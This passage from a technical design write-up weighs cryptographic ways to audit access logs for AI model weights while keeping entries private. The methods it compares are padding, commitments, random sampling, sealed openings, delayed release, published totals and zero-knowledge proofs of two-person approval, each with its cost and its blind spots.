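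The developer has to decide this when it writes the entry, because the commitment is binding. Ordinary employees cannot do it because they don't control the program that writes the log, but the company itself could, as could an intruder who takes over that program. Either could also leave the access out altogether, so records could go missing even without padding.

Padding does remove an easy check. Suppose a cloud company that stores the weights counts 38 reads of the files between two and three o'clock. If the log has no padding, the company can compare this count with the number of entries for that hour without opening any of them. With padding, there are always 50 entries, so the comparison can't show whether all 38 reads were logged.

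The developer can restore the check by proving to the cloud company alone how many of the hour's entries are real. Each entry would include a Pedersen commitment to 1 if it is real and 0 if it is padding. Multiplying such commitments adds the numbers inside them. In the small group, commitments to 1, 0 and 1 with the openings 2, 5 and 3 are 18, 13 and 8, and their product is 9. The developer opens only this product, as 2^2 · 3^10, and so proves that two of the three entries are real without showing which. It also has to prove that every commitment contains 0 or 1, because a hidden −1 would cancel out a real access.

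If the developer had marked one of the 38 reads as padding, its proven total would be 37, and it would have to explain the difference. This check works only if someone outside the company has an independent count.

### Opening a random sample

A vetted auditor could open some entries each day and check them against the rules. Suppose that 12 of a day's 1,200 entries are improper, for example because they lack a second approval. The chance that a random sample of n entries misses all 12 is

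(1200 − n)/1200 × (1199 − n)/1199 × … × (1189 − n)/1189

With a sample of n = 30 entries, the chance of finding no improper entries is 74%, so the chance of finding at least one is 26%. With n = 300, the chance of finding at least one is 97%.

| Improper entries among 1,200 | Chance that a sample of 30 finds one | Chance that a sample of 300 finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 12 | 26% | 97% |
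| 60 | 79% | over 99.99% |
| any number, all marked as padding | 0% | 0% |

Sampling is therefore suited to finding repeated violations, such as a team often skipping the second approval. A team that did so 12 times a day would probably be caught within a week, even with samples of 30. But a theft may need only one access, and the auditor would have to open 1,140 of the 1,200 entries to have a 95% chance of finding a single improper one.

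The auditor has to choose the sample after the witnesses have countersigned the root. If a formula derived the sample from the root, the developer could change the random openings in its padding and recompute the root until the sample missed every improper entry. With a sample of 300, this would take about 32 attempts. The auditor should also count an entry as improper if the developer claims to have lost its opening, because otherwise the developer could use that claim to hide improper entries.

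Each opening reveals something, and the openings add up:

- An employee who accesses the weights four times a month has a 70% chance of appearing in the auditor's samples within a year, even at 30 entries a day.
- On an ordinary day, about 5 of 30 opened entries are real, and in release week about 22 are. One day's sample can therefore show the auditor the surge that the padding was meant to hide.
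- The numbers in the labels give away accesses that the auditor never opened. If it sees "copy 7|42" on 3 March and "copy 7|97" on 5 April, it knows that the copy had 55 accesses in between.

The developer can reduce this by opening only some of the fields. To check two-person approval, the auditor needs the type, the time and proof of a valid approval. The co-commitments or the traceable signatures provide that proof without revealing a name. Withholding the label proofs too hides the sequence numbers, but then the auditor can't check that the entry is filed under the right copy and person.

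### Sealed openings

The developer could also let the auditor open every entry. It would encrypt each record and its openings with the auditor's public key and send the sealed record with the batch. If every sealed record is 512 bytes long, a year of them takes about 224 MB. Padding entries need sealed records of the same length. Otherwise, the auditor's staff and anyone watching the connection could pick them out.

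With sealed openings, the developer cannot refuse or delay an investigation, which it could do if the auditor had to request each record. The developer could still seal meaningless data, so the auditor should decrypt a few records from each batch on arrival and check them against the commitments.

However, the auditor now holds the names, machines and working patterns from every year it has served. An intruder who steals its key gets all of them without breaking into the developer's systems. Splitting the key among several trustees who act only on logged requests, as in transparent decryption, would limit this risk, and the developer would probably insist on it.

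### Delayed release and published totals

Some of these secrets become less sensitive over time. The surge of accesses before a model's release is no longer sensitive once the model is out. Machine identifiers matter less once the developer has scrapped the machines. Staff names may stay sensitive for as long as those people work in AI. Committing to each field separately lets the developer reveal them at different times. For example, it could publish the time, action and copy of every access after a year and keep the names hidden.

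As with the sealed court orders, outsiders would know the release date and could point to any entries still closed after it, so the developer could not publish only some of the old records unnoticed. But an outsider who finds a theft in a year-old record is too late to prevent the harm, so delayed release mainly deters a developer that expects to be held to account later.

*Speranza* mentions the opposite arrangement for software signing, in which information starts out public and its owner can have it removed on request. This lets outsiders react at once, but for access to weights, secrecy usually matters most in the first days.

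Published totals reveal less than either. The developer can multiply a month's 36,000 commitments together and open only the total number of real accesses, then do the same for accesses that had a second approval. If the two totals are 6,000 and 5,990, ten accesses lacked the required second approval. The public doesn't learn who made them or on which days. Daily totals would reveal the pattern that the padding hides, and even monthly totals would reveal a release if the developer's releases were infrequent.

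An outsider also can't tell from a total which ten accesses need investigation. The total would be most useful if a regulator and the developer agreed in advance that any shortfall gave the auditor the right to open the entries concerned.

### Proving a rule over hidden records

The strongest of these options in principle is a zero-knowledge proof that every entry follows the rules. For two-person approval, the developer would prove the following for each entry without opening it:

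*Either the type is "padding", or the approver is on the list, is not the person who accessed the weights, and approved the access no more than 15 minutes before it took place.*

This is practical because the log gets few entries. *Speranza* notes that outsiders can check every change to the ownership of software packages, because a large repository has only about 12 changes an hour, while a key directory has far too many to check this way. An access log with 50 entries an hour is much closer in volume to the package repository.

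With general-purpose proofs, most of the work is recomputing the SHA-256 commitments. The four fields that the rule concerns take about 13 blocks per entry, or 260,000 equations at the rate given earlier, so a day's 1,200 entries take about 312 million. If a server handles a million equations a second, it would need just over five minutes. Checking an ordinary digital signature inside such a proof may take around two million equations, so one approval signature per entry would add about 40 minutes. These are rough estimates, but even ten times as much work would fit into a day on one machine.

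The developer could reduce the work by using Pedersen commitments for the fields used in rules. Co-commitments then prove in under a millisecond that the approver is on the list. To prove that the approval came first, the developer can subtract one committed time from the other and show that the difference is positive. Eskandarian and colleagues' proof of a missing entry compares times in this way, and most of its five seconds presumably went on the signatures it also has to cover. Pedersen commitments are not binding against a large quantum computer, so the HMAC commitments should also stay in the record, with a proof that the two agree.

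The computation required is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle. The weak point is that the rule has to exempt padding, since nobody approves a fake entry, so a real access marked as padding also satisfies it. Requiring approvals for padding too would make matters worse, because approvers would get used to signing meaningless requests. The proof is worth much more when an independent party, such as the cloud company, confirms the number of real entries for each hour.

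A developer could combine several of these options. For example, it could prove to everyone that the approval rule was followed, publish quarterly totals, and leave sealed openings with an auditor that may use them only after an incident. The table treats each option separately.

| Option | What witnesses and the public see | What the vetted auditor sees | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
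| Hidden entries only | an hourly root and 50 new entries | masked labels and commitments | any improper access |
| Sample of 30 entries a day | the same | 30 records a day, and roughly how many entries are real | most single improper accesses, and any marked as padding |
| Sealed openings | the same | every record | accesses marked as padding |
| Release after a year | times, actions and copies from a year ago, without names | the same as the public | everything for a year, and accesses marked as padding for good |
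| Published totals | numbers of real and approved accesses each month | the same | which accesses broke the rule, and any marked as padding |
| Proof of two-person approval | that every entry is padding or has an approver from the list | the same, and the approvers' names if it holds a tracing key | accesses marked as padding, and approvals given for a bad reason |
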